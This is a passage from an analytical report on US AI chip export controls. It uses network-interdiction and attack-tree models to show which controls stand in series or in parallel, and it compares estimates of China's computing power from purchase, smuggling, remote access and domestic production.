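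The most that can get through equals the capacity of the network's narrowest cut, where a cut consists of links rather than steps. This is the max-flow min-cut theorem, which dates from the 1950s. Everything has to cross every cut, so no more can arrive than the narrowest one can carry. To see that this much can arrive, suppose the adversary already has the largest possible flow, and mark every point that one more chip could reach from the supplier, using spare capacity or rerouting what is already moving. The buyer cannot be among the marked points, or the flow could be larger. Every link leading out of the marked area must be full, and nothing can be flowing back in. Those full links form a cut, and the flow equals its capacity.

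In a small network, a distributor can handle 10,000 chips a year, and three smuggling routes lead from it to a prohibited buyer, with capacities of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. The distributor alone is a cut of 10,000 and the three routes together are a cut of 9,000, so 9,000 chips arrive each year. Adding a control halves the capacity of whatever it applies to.

| Where the controls go | Number of controls | Chips arriving per year |
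|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 9,000 |
| Largest route | 1 | 7,000 |
| Two largest routes | 2 | 5,500 |
| All three routes | 3 | 4,500 |
| Distributor | 1 | 5,000 |

One control on the distributor stops more chips than two on separate routes and nearly as many as three. This is the basic argument for controlling steps that all routes share, and in AI the usual candidates are chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. But the argument depends on the distributor having little spare capacity. If it could handle 20,000 chips, halving that would leave 10,000, and the full 9,000 would still arrive. Controls can also make each other redundant. With the distributor down to 5,000, closing the largest route would not stop any more chips, because the other two can carry 5,000 between them.

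The best place for a control is the cut with the least capacity left after the defender has spent the budget on it, and this is not always the narrowest cut. Suppose the defender can close one link completely. The three routes form the narrowest cut, but closing the largest of them still leaves 5,000 chips a year. The distributor is a wider cut, but it is a single link, so closing it stops everything. On large networks the best choice is hard to compute, because the defender has to compare a huge number of combinations.

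Controls can also fail. In *Stochastic Network Interdiction*, Cormican, Morton and Wood (1998) let each attempt to block a link succeed or fail at random, and minimise the adversary's average flow. If each attempt in the example works half the time, one attempt on the distributor and three independent attempts on the routes both leave an average of 4,500 chips a year. With the attempt on the distributor, either all 9,000 chips arrive or none do, each half the time. With separate attempts on the routes, all 9,000 arrive only one time in eight, but some chips get through seven times in eight. If the adversary needs 6,000 chips to train a large model, the separate controls are better, because they let that many through three times in eight rather than half the time. If 1,000 chips are enough, the control on the distributor is much better.

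### What the smuggler can see

In the models so far, the adversary sees every control before choosing a route. Morton, Pan and Saeger relaxed this assumption in *Models for Nuclear Smuggling Interdiction* (2007), where the defender decides which places, such as border crossings, get radiation detectors. The smuggler takes the route with the best chance of evading detection. (The chances of evading each detector multiply along a route, but their logarithms add, so this is another shortest-path problem.) The defender does not know where the smuggler will start or finish, only the probability of each pair of start and end points.

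In one model, the smuggler knows where all the detectors are and agrees with the defender about how likely each is to work. In the other, the two sides may have different beliefs, for example because the smuggler knows about only some of the detectors. The smuggler chooses a route based on their own beliefs, but their chance of evading detection depends on the true probabilities.

The difference can be large. Suppose a smuggler has a 0.9 chance of getting through a northern crossing and a 0.8 chance at a southern one, and a detector reduces either chance by 70%. A visible detector in the north sends the smuggler south, where the chance is still 0.8. If the detector is hidden, the smuggler still goes north and gets through with probability 0.27. The defender would need two visible detectors, one at each crossing, to achieve the same result. Hiding a detector in the south has no effect, because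 the smuggler was not going there. The advantage in the north may not last, because a smuggling ring that keeps losing shipments at one crossing will eventually try the other.

Concealment also has the drawback that a smuggler can't be deterred by a detector they don't know about. If the smuggler gives up whenever the chance of success looks lower than one in two, two visible detectors prevent the attempt, while two hidden ones still let 27% of attempts through. In this example, the defender should hide a single detector but display two. Taquechel and Lewis likewise find that displaying defences works better than concealing them under some conditions.

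A defender can also announce that inspections happen without revealing where. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-person zero-sum games for network interdiction*, modelled US and allied forces trying to stop drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. The inspector checks one link. The smuggler knows how effective an inspection would be on each link but not which one will be inspected, and both sides do best by choosing at random with carefully chosen odds. If an inspection catches 60% of smugglers on one road and 30% on another, the inspector should spend a third of the time on the first road and two thirds on the second. The smuggler then faces a 20% risk on either. The second road needs more time because inspections work less well there, and smugglers would all take it if it got less. A checkpoint on a bridge that both roads cross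 would do better even if it caught only 25%, because the inspector could stay there all the time.

An adversary can plan around the licence rules and thresholds in export controls because governments have to publish them. But governments do not have to disclose which shipments customs officers will open or which resellers are under investigation.

According to UT Austin's *Improving detection of nuclear smuggling goal of computer model of mechanical engineers* (2007), Los Alamos National Laboratory had used Morton and Pan's basic model over the previous four years to advise on detector placement in Russia. This is evidence that officials found the model usable, but it is little evidence of how many smugglers the detectors stopped. *Securing a border under asymmetric information* (2014) models a defender who sees the system differently from the smuggler, and probably more accurately. With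 chips, the smugglers could easily have the more accurate picture, because they know which of their shipments arrived.

### Routes missing from the map

All these models assume that the defender has a complete list of links, though the defender may be unsure where a smuggler will start, whether a control will work or what the adversary believes. Brown and Cox's method of preparing for the worst case still relies on this assumption, because the defender can only prepare for cases that somebody has listed.

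If a plan is judged by how much it raises the adversary's cost, one missing route can cancel most of its benefit. In the three-route example, the best use of $10 million raised the adversary's cost from $10 million to $17 million. If an unlisted route costs $12 million, the adversary takes it, and the defender could have achieved the same result by spending $2 million on P. An unlisted route that costs $18 million doesn't affect that plan, but a defender with twice the budget would expect to raise the cost to about $21 million and would reach only $18 million. Raising the cost of the known routes makes it more likely that an unknown one is the cheapest.

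When a model measures quantity, leaving out a route causes an error no larger than that route's capacity, but the error can still change the choice of control. In the distributor example, halving the capacity of all three routes let 4,500 chips through a year, while halving the distributor's capacity let 5,000 through. If the distributor also has an unlisted fourth route that can carry 1,500, the controls on the three known routes let 6,000 through, while the control on the distributor still limits the total to 5,000. A defender who controls a common step does not need to know every route beyond it, which may be a better reason to control that step than needing fewer controls. This does not protect against routes that avoid the step. If the extra 1,500 chips came from another supplier, 6,500 would arrive despite the control on the distributor.

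## Which AI controls stand in series and which in parallel

The routes in an attack tree depend on the adversary's goal. An intelligence service may want to run someone else's model, a company may want to train its own, and a country may want to stay near the frontier for a decade. The same controls appear in the trees for all three goals, but under different gates.

### Three goals

To run a frontier model, an adversary needs both its weights and enough computing power, so stealing the weights does not remove the need for chips. An attack tree shows these two requirements joined by an AND gate, with a separate OR gate below each. The adversary can download published weights, steal unpublished ones or train a model from scratch. It can get computing power by buying chips legally, diverting them, using them remotely or producing them domestically. A laboratory needs few chips to study the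 model, but a company needs a great many to serve it to millions of people.

Someone who only wants the model's answers can also become a customer of the company that runs it. This route requires neither weights nor chips, so it is an alternative to the whole AND gate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three lines of defence against terrorists and small hostile states: tracking chips ("compute security"), protecting weights and research ideas ("information security"), and building safeguards into models ("AI security"). A group that wants to run its own copy of an unpublished model has to get past both compute security and information security, so those two are in series. AI security mainly guards the other route, through the developer's service, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The group therefore faces two barriers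 on the first route and one on the second, not the three that a simple count would suggest. If the developer publishes the weights, only compute security is left on the first route, and a small group may not need many chips.

Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and skilled people. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats computing power as capital, which produces nothing until researchers put it to work. Most controls are on the computing-power branch, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Officials can deny people chips, count operations, and detect large training runs because the runs use so much electricity. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control in all these ways.

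Governments can control computing power better than the other branches, but it is also the branch with four alternative routes beneath it. As an invented example, suppose each route independently supplies enough computing power with probability 0.5, and the adversary can get the data with probability 0.9 and the people with probability 0.8. The chance of training the model is then 0.94 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.68. Completely closing one route lowers this only to 0.63, while halving the chance of finding the people lowers it to 0.34.

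This does not make controls on people a good idea. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts China among the few countries where leading AI research takes place. For China, the probabilities for data and people are probably close to 1 already, and controlling a branch that the adversary has already completed protects nothing. A heavy-handed control could even help the adversary. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who warn that removing them would drive their talent abroad.

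A country that wants to keep up for years must get around the controls repeatedly. By Ansari's figures, the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a developer that started level with the leaders and added no chips would have a sixteenth of their training compute after two years.

One-off routes lose most of their value when the adversary's goal is to keep up with new models. Suppose an adversary has a 30% chance of stealing the weights of each new generation of a model, independently of the others. Over five generations, the chance of getting at least one is 83%, but the chance of getting all five is 0.2%. An attack tree would therefore join the five thefts with an OR gate if the adversary wants one capable model, and with something close to an AND gate if it relies on theft to keep up.

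The sources of computing power also differ in how easily they can be cut off. A cloud company can drop a customer overnight, and a new administration can stop issuing licences. Domestic production is the hardest for Washington to interrupt, so it matters more to a country planning for ten years than to a company planning one training run. Buying chips can also meet a country's needs while it develops its own production, and Tang and Tran expect H200 imports to play this temporary role for China. Purchase and domestic production would then be alternatives in any one year, but over a decade the first would support the second.

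### Many layers or one easy way in

Two policy papers from 2026 describe the adversary's problem in nearly opposite ways. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argues that any single point of control will fail, because smugglers move chips and developers learn to do more with fewer. It therefore recommends that the United States and its partners govern in layers, with compute thresholds on training, limits on who can run which queries on a model and at what scale, and checks on who can reach frontier systems through the cloud. It argues that evading all three at once is much harder than evading one or two.

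This is true if the adversary has to get around all three controls, which means they must be joined by an AND gate. The table shows whether the routes in the tree meet that condition, on the generous assumption that a training threshold would work even on chips the adversary owns.

| What the adversary does | Training threshold | Query limits | Cloud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a large model on its own chips | Yes | No | No |
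| Trains a large model on rented chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses an American model as a customer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs stolen or published weights on its own chips | No | No | No |
| Distils an American model into a large new one on rented chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three layers reinforce each other on some routes but mostly cover different ones. Only an adversary who combines distillation with large-scale training on rented chips faces all three, while someone who runs stolen weights on diverted chips faces none.

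The proposal may still be sound, because three controls on three routes come closer to blocking every route than three controls on one. But their strengths do not multiply, and the adversary may need a gap in only one of them. Chatham House warns that separate national regimes would leave such gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen.

Tang and Tran, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for firms that cannot import chips, because rented computing power had become good enough for frontier development and no dedicated regime controlled it. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill on cloud security in June, he said adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy" (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

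This picture assumes an OR gate, which fits the part of the tree just below computing power. It does not fit the gates higher up, because renting chips doesn't provide researchers or another developer's model weights. Even among the sources of computing power, a developer can combine supplies by renting some chips and buying others.

Tang and Tran recognise that firms could switch to other routes if the easiest one were closed. If the rules on renting tighten while some chips are still obtainable, they expect firms to turn to buying hardware, with more pressure on smuggling. If China can import more H200s, demand for American cloud services could fall, because owning chips can be cheaper and more predictable. If the definition of remote access varies between countries, customers may move to foreign providers or to American providers' data centres abroad. In each case the customer compares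 routes, as the adversary does in the interdiction models.

The memo also predates the licence requirement of November 2026 for large data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole. Renting may therefore no longer be the easiest route, but an OR gate still joins it to the other routes.

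### Nine conditions on one route

The H200 rule of January 2026 is close to a pure AND gate, because an exporter must meet nine conditions to get a case-by-case review. If the exporter doesn't provide the certifications, the Bureau of Industry and Security goes back to presuming denial.

| What the exporter must do | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Report US sales of the chip and its performance | Exporter |
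| Certify that exports will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US users | Exporter |
| Show that exports to China and Macau are at most half of US sales, by computing power | Exporter |
| Confirm that no military, weapons-related or blacklisted user is involved, even remotely | Exporter |
| Describe how the recipient screens its customers | Recipient |
| List remote users in, or with parent companies in, China and seven other places | Recipient or another party to the sale |
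| Verify that a recipient who rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them without permission | Exporter, through the recipient if necessary |
| Describe physical security at the recipient's site | Exporter |
| Have a laboratory test every shipment, by sample if it chooses | Independent US laboratory |

The nine conditions are in series, but they serve different purposes. The condition about US orders protects American customers and has little to do with what a Chinese buyer could do with the chips. The limit of half of US sales caps capacity. If American customers have received 600,000 units of a chip, no more than 300,000 can go to China under this policy, even if the buyers meet every other condition. The cap is based on all US shipments since the chip first went on sale there, so it grows only while Americans keep ordering. For an ageing chip like the H200, it will eventually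 stop rising.

The conditions about users are also unlikely to fail independently, because the exporter relies largely on the recipient for information about the site and its customers. A single lie could defeat the screening condition, the list of remote users and the confirmation about military use. The Bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications. Tang and Tran doubt that it can do so effectively once the chips are in China, where owners can move them, shell companies can hide the real user, and civilian and military work are hard to tell apart.

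An exporter that meets all nine conditions qualifies only for a review, and officials may still refuse. The next barrier is import approval in China. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese regulators have approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases a minimum amount of domestic hardware.

All this applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A presumption of denial still applies to H200s sent to China from a third country and to those meant for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States first. Tang and Tran note that this also lets Washington collect a 25% tariff.

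A tenth condition would make licensed purchase harder but would not affect diversion, because smugglers don't apply for licences. The conditions also cover remote access, but only to chips sold under these licences. The rule changed the tree more by reopening a route that the Bureau had mostly kept closed. This adds to the computing power available to China even if every barrier on the route works as intended.

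### One rule for several routes

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 instead spread controls over much of the tree. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) called it the United States' most comprehensive attempt to use its dominance, from chips to cloud services, to regulate worldwide access to computing power.

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, then exempted or favoured some destinations. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes how the Bureau sorted countries into three tiers. The first was the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, where companies from any of them could get chips fairly freely. The third was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, where licence applications faced a presumption of denial. All other countries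 were in the second tier, each capped at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the three years to 2027. A country that gave security assurances could have its cap doubled. Approved data-centre companies had separate, larger allowances.

Each part of the rule bears on a different route:

- The licence requirement covered direct purchase.
- The caps were aimed at diversion. CSIS explains them as an admission that officials could not police every buyer, so the rule limited the surplus of chips in the countries from which smugglers might get them.
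- Approved data centres had to accept security guidelines that restricted training the most advanced models for customers from outside the first tier. A separate warning told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they meant to export the result.
- A new control on weights, the first of its kind, required a licence to export unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau would presume denial for companies from outside the first tier.

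The control on weights covered sales and transfers of finished American models and put a second barrier on remote access. A Chinese developer that trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia would have to move the weights to use them at home, and the rule extended US jurisdiction to weights that anyone produced with controlled US chips, even abroad. For this reason, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) urged the government to keep the weight protections whatever happened to the rest of the rule. It argued that keeping chips in American or allied data centres was not enough if adversaries could train on them through the cloud.

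The cut still had gaps. Published weights were exempt, and so were unpublished models weaker than the best published one. A developer could avoid the weights control by publishing its model, although CSIS points out that a cloud company could not be sure beforehand that a customer would keep a promise to publish. The chip rules also let each company in the first two tiers import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and outside the country cap. Thirty companies buying that much for one year would together exceed their country's three-year allowance.

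Any threshold leaves activity below it uncontrolled. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo saw this problem in cloud monitoring. They said that if a developer could split a sensitive job among about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower, so providers would have to monitor many more ordinary customers.

Critics also doubted that a broad cut would last. Harithas argued in the CSIS analysis that countries in the second tier would resent their dependence on Washington and look for alternatives. They might turn to openly published models, many of them Chinese, or pool their money to develop modest chips of their own. In attack-tree terms, controlling more routes would have given more countries a reason to build new ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule's rescission in *Department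 of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), so nobody knows whether he was right. Harithas also thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule, so his longer-range forecasts deserve some caution.

### Equipment and memory

Every advanced chip depends on chipmaking equipment, but of the four sources of computing power, the US equipment controls affect only domestic production. The controls apply to equipment for plants in China and other embargoed countries. They do not stop TSMC from equipping the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips.

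The same goes for high-bandwidth memory. A finished Nvidia processor comes with its memory attached. Controls on the sale of separate memory stacks matter to companies that assemble their own processors, such as Huawei.

Within domestic production, controls stand both in series and in parallel. A modern AI processor needs a logic chip and high-bandwidth memory (an AND gate), and a Chinese company can get each part in two ways (an OR gate). It can have its logic chips made in China or order them from a foreign foundry, and it can import the memory or get it from a Chinese plant. A rule that the Bureau issued in the same week as the Diffusion Rule covers the foreign foundries. According to Covington, they must presume that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre technology or better is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer vouches for it or the packaged chip has fewer than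 30 billion transistors. The rule also extended the existing controls on Chinese memory plants by widening the definition of advanced memory chips.

Leaving aside parts that companies stockpiled earlier, there are four combinations:

| Logic chip | Memory | Controls in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign foundry | Imported | Foundry rule, memory control |
| Foreign foundry | Made in China | Foundry rule, equipment control |
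| Made in China | Imported | Equipment control, memory control |
| Made in China | Made in China | Equipment control, for both parts |

An effective equipment control would close three of these routes by itself, leaving only the one in which both parts come from abroad. Adding either the foundry rule or the memory control would close that one too. Without the equipment control, the foundry rule and the memory control together would leave China free to make everything at home. The equipment control therefore belongs to every minimal cut of domestic production, which is a better argument for it than the fact that all chips need the equipment.

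In practice, no control closes a route completely. A chip plant keeps the machines it already has, so restrictions on new equipment limit the growth of Chinese output more than its current level. They do little to stop a company from training a model this year, but matter far more to a country that wants to expand its chip supply for a decade without American permission.

### When one input can partly replace another

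AND and OR gates treat two inputs as either indispensable or interchangeable. Researchers and computing power are somewhere in between. A company with few chips can have its researchers design experiments more carefully, but it cannot replace all its chips with researchers. Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

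Here K is computing power, L is research labour, F is the effective research effort they produce together, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily computing power and research labour can replace each other. As σ approaches 0, the formula becomes the smaller of K and L, which is the AND gate for capacity. As σ approaches infinity, it becomes the weighted sum γK + (1−γ)L, which corresponds to the OR gate for capacity, where supplies add. At σ = 1, the formula is undefined, and its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ), replaces it.

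In this example, the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, and a chip control then cuts computing power by 90%.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort left with the same staff | Staff needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (AND) | 10% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| Unlimited (additive) | 55% | 1.9 times as many |

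If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips sets a limit that hiring more researchers cannot raise, but if σ is above 1, a country with plenty of researchers can, in theory, make up for the shortage by hiring.

The elasticity of 2.58 in the table is the baseline estimate from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which examines whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development without more chips. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity by comparing prices with firms' choices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, and if firms responded by using much more of it per employee, the two must be fairly good substitutes. The estimate has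 a standard error of 0.34.

The second model changes one assumption, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which corresponds to a pure AND gate.

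So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions about export controls. A Chinese laboratory can make up for missing chips with more and better researchers if the baseline is right, but not if the second model is right.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. They report that the baseline result holds up in several checks, but when they calculate the price of computing power differently, the elasticity drops to 0.89, below the dividing line. The baseline is also implausible far from the data. With equal weights, an elasticity of 2.58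 implies that a company with no chips would keep about a third of its research effort.

The second model is probably more accurate for training at the frontier, because developers eventually have to test their ideas at scale. But a company content to stay a little behind can learn a lot from smaller experiments, so for it the two inputs may be fairly good substitutes. Chatham House credits the success of DeepSeek, the usual example, to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the best chips, but CSIS notes that DeepSeek still trained on Nvidia's H800s. Its success is evidence that clever engineering can stretch a limited supply of chips, but it is little evidence that a developer could do without them.

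These estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu model a later period in which AI systems work alongside human researchers, and the number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power the company can spare to run them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise models automated researchers whose supply depends on computing power. Computing power then becomes a common step beneath two branches of the training tree, because it provides both the experiments and part of the workforce. In the extreme case where AI does all the research, cutting a company's chips by 90% across the board would cut both inputs by 90%, so the formula gives a 90% fall in research effort whatever the elasticity.

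## Estimates of the computing power each route supplies

Several analysts have estimated how much computing power China gets from each of its four sources: legal purchase, diversion, remote access and domestic production. Their evidence is uneven because chipmakers publish their sales, while smuggled sales go unreported and cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their chips.

### Counting chips by source

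The most complete count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026 by the newsletter ChinaTalk. The newsletter's analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or produced, plus those they could rent abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
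| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their filings show roughly what they sold. Nearly half of the imported computing power comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed for China with little arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth. The H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a trained model, so measuring it in H100e understates its value for that purpose.

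The count leaves out the H200s that Washington began to allow in December 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If that is right, Beijing's approval is the tightest limit on this route, and granting it could more than double China's legal imports to date.

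For domestic chips, ChinaTalk multiplied each model's shipments by its advertised performance, which Chinese chips may not reach in practice. Huawei's Ascend processors make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, but many of them contain foreign silicon. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated Ascend shipments at 507,000 for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, and thought shipments would have been much lower without that stockpile. In the attack tree, those dies belong under the foreign foundry. Treating the whole 904,000 as the output of Chinese plants would overestimate what the plants can do once the stockpile is gone.

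Remote access is the largest source of computing power and the least certain. ChinaTalk set a range for each known project, including a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting totals. The four major American cloud companies would not tell the newsletter what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. The US government may not have known either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026.

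The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for China from public lists of data centres are lower bounds, because the lists cover only verified systems and China's data are opaque.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e for the total. These bounds are almost exactly the sums of the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds, so they correspond to cases where all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range should be narrower, perhaps 2.2 million to 4 million.

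### Checks on the total

Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the total from demand. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, surveillance systems and other services need 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000 H100e. Training adds another 128,000. He also assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are active at a given moment, which brings the total to 2.8 million H100e.

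The two analysts compared numbers only after finishing, but the match between their estimates is weak evidence. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which would put the total between 1.9 million (at 30%) and 5.6 million (at 10%). He also seems to adjust for idle chips twice, once in the 55% and again in the 20%. Dividing only the busy chips and the training pool by 20% would give about 1.8 million.

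Customs records provide a better check on ChinaTalk's figures, at least for chips inside China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has used them to estimate where chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in China, including China's own chips. Excluding remote access, ChinaTalk's figures add up to 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the world total that ChinaTalk uses.

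A reader of the first ChinaTalk article also pointed to a Chinese government speech, which gave the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). An H100 delivers about two petaflops with 8-bit numbers and one with 16-bit numbers. The official figure is therefore equivalent to about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit numbers or about 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit numbers, and only the 16-bit figure is close to the count.

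### Estimating smuggling from both ends

ChinaTalk based its smuggling figure for 2024 on CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips. For 2025 it ran its own simulation, which first gave a median of 240,000 H100e. News of a single case then raised the median by 30%, to 312,000. US prosecutors had charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, over servers worth about $2.5 billion.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting those that leave the legitimate supply chain and those that reach users in China, usually through a dealer. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two counts should roughly agree.

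The diversion estimate starts from indictments and investigative reporting. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips (about 111,000). Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales the result up to include unreported smuggling.

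The estimate of total smuggling depends on the detection rate, which is the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%. It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. If 140,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China, the total smuggled was 560,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25%, 1.4 million at 10%, and about 230,000 at 60%.

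Epoch AI bases the 25% figure on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable for smuggling rings that are eventually caught, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many have never been caught. The analogy with tax evasion is also loose.

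The Megaspeed case shows how uncertain the starting figure is. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 chips. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by about two fifths. Epoch AI allowed for this possibility by starting its range for Megaspeed at zero. But Grunewald also cites a news report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, based on two people who know her. That would be more chips than all the cases in Epoch AI's table combined, though it is unclear how many of them came from Megaspeed.

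Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It also assumes that most dealers sell 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US government blocked the H20. It then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass the dealers. Because the ranges are so wide, a few very large dealers can dominate the result.

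| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval has a higher lower bound than either of the other two because Epoch AI averages random draws from both estimates, and the two draws are seldom both very low. The narrowing is justified only if the two methods err independently. They may not, since both rely on investigative reporting, and some of the servers that journalists saw on sale in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The agreement between the medians is still useful, because an estimate based on dealers and one based on indictments could have differed widely.

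Epoch AI's combined median is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000. Epoch AI counts more chips and assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s.

### Trade gaps and gigawatts

Trade statistics can reveal smuggling that no prosecutor or journalist has found. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers like those in the Supermicro case, at the same prices, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. That is well within the range of the smuggling estimates, but it covers only shipments from Malaysia that Chinese customs recorded.

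In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find a larger gap in later trade data, worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. They acknowledge that trade records never match perfectly. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia can create a gap without any fraud. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China is free to buy. They suspect AI chips mainly because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers cost.

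Members of the same research firm had already published a much higher figure for chips. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding those Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. The figure comes from a commercial model that tracks chips from production to destination. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it to as many as 1.5 million processors, which implies one kilowatt each.

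If those were all H100s, the total would be 1.5 million H100e, close to the top of Epoch AI's interval. The true total could be lower, because servers and cooling also use power, or higher, because newer chips do more computing per kilowatt. The figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026, after Epoch AI's cut-off. Only subscribers can see the detailed data, so other researchers cannot easily check the figure, and it deserves less weight than an estimate with published assumptions. But if it is even roughly right, smuggling rivals remote access as China's largest source of computing power.

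### Huawei's output

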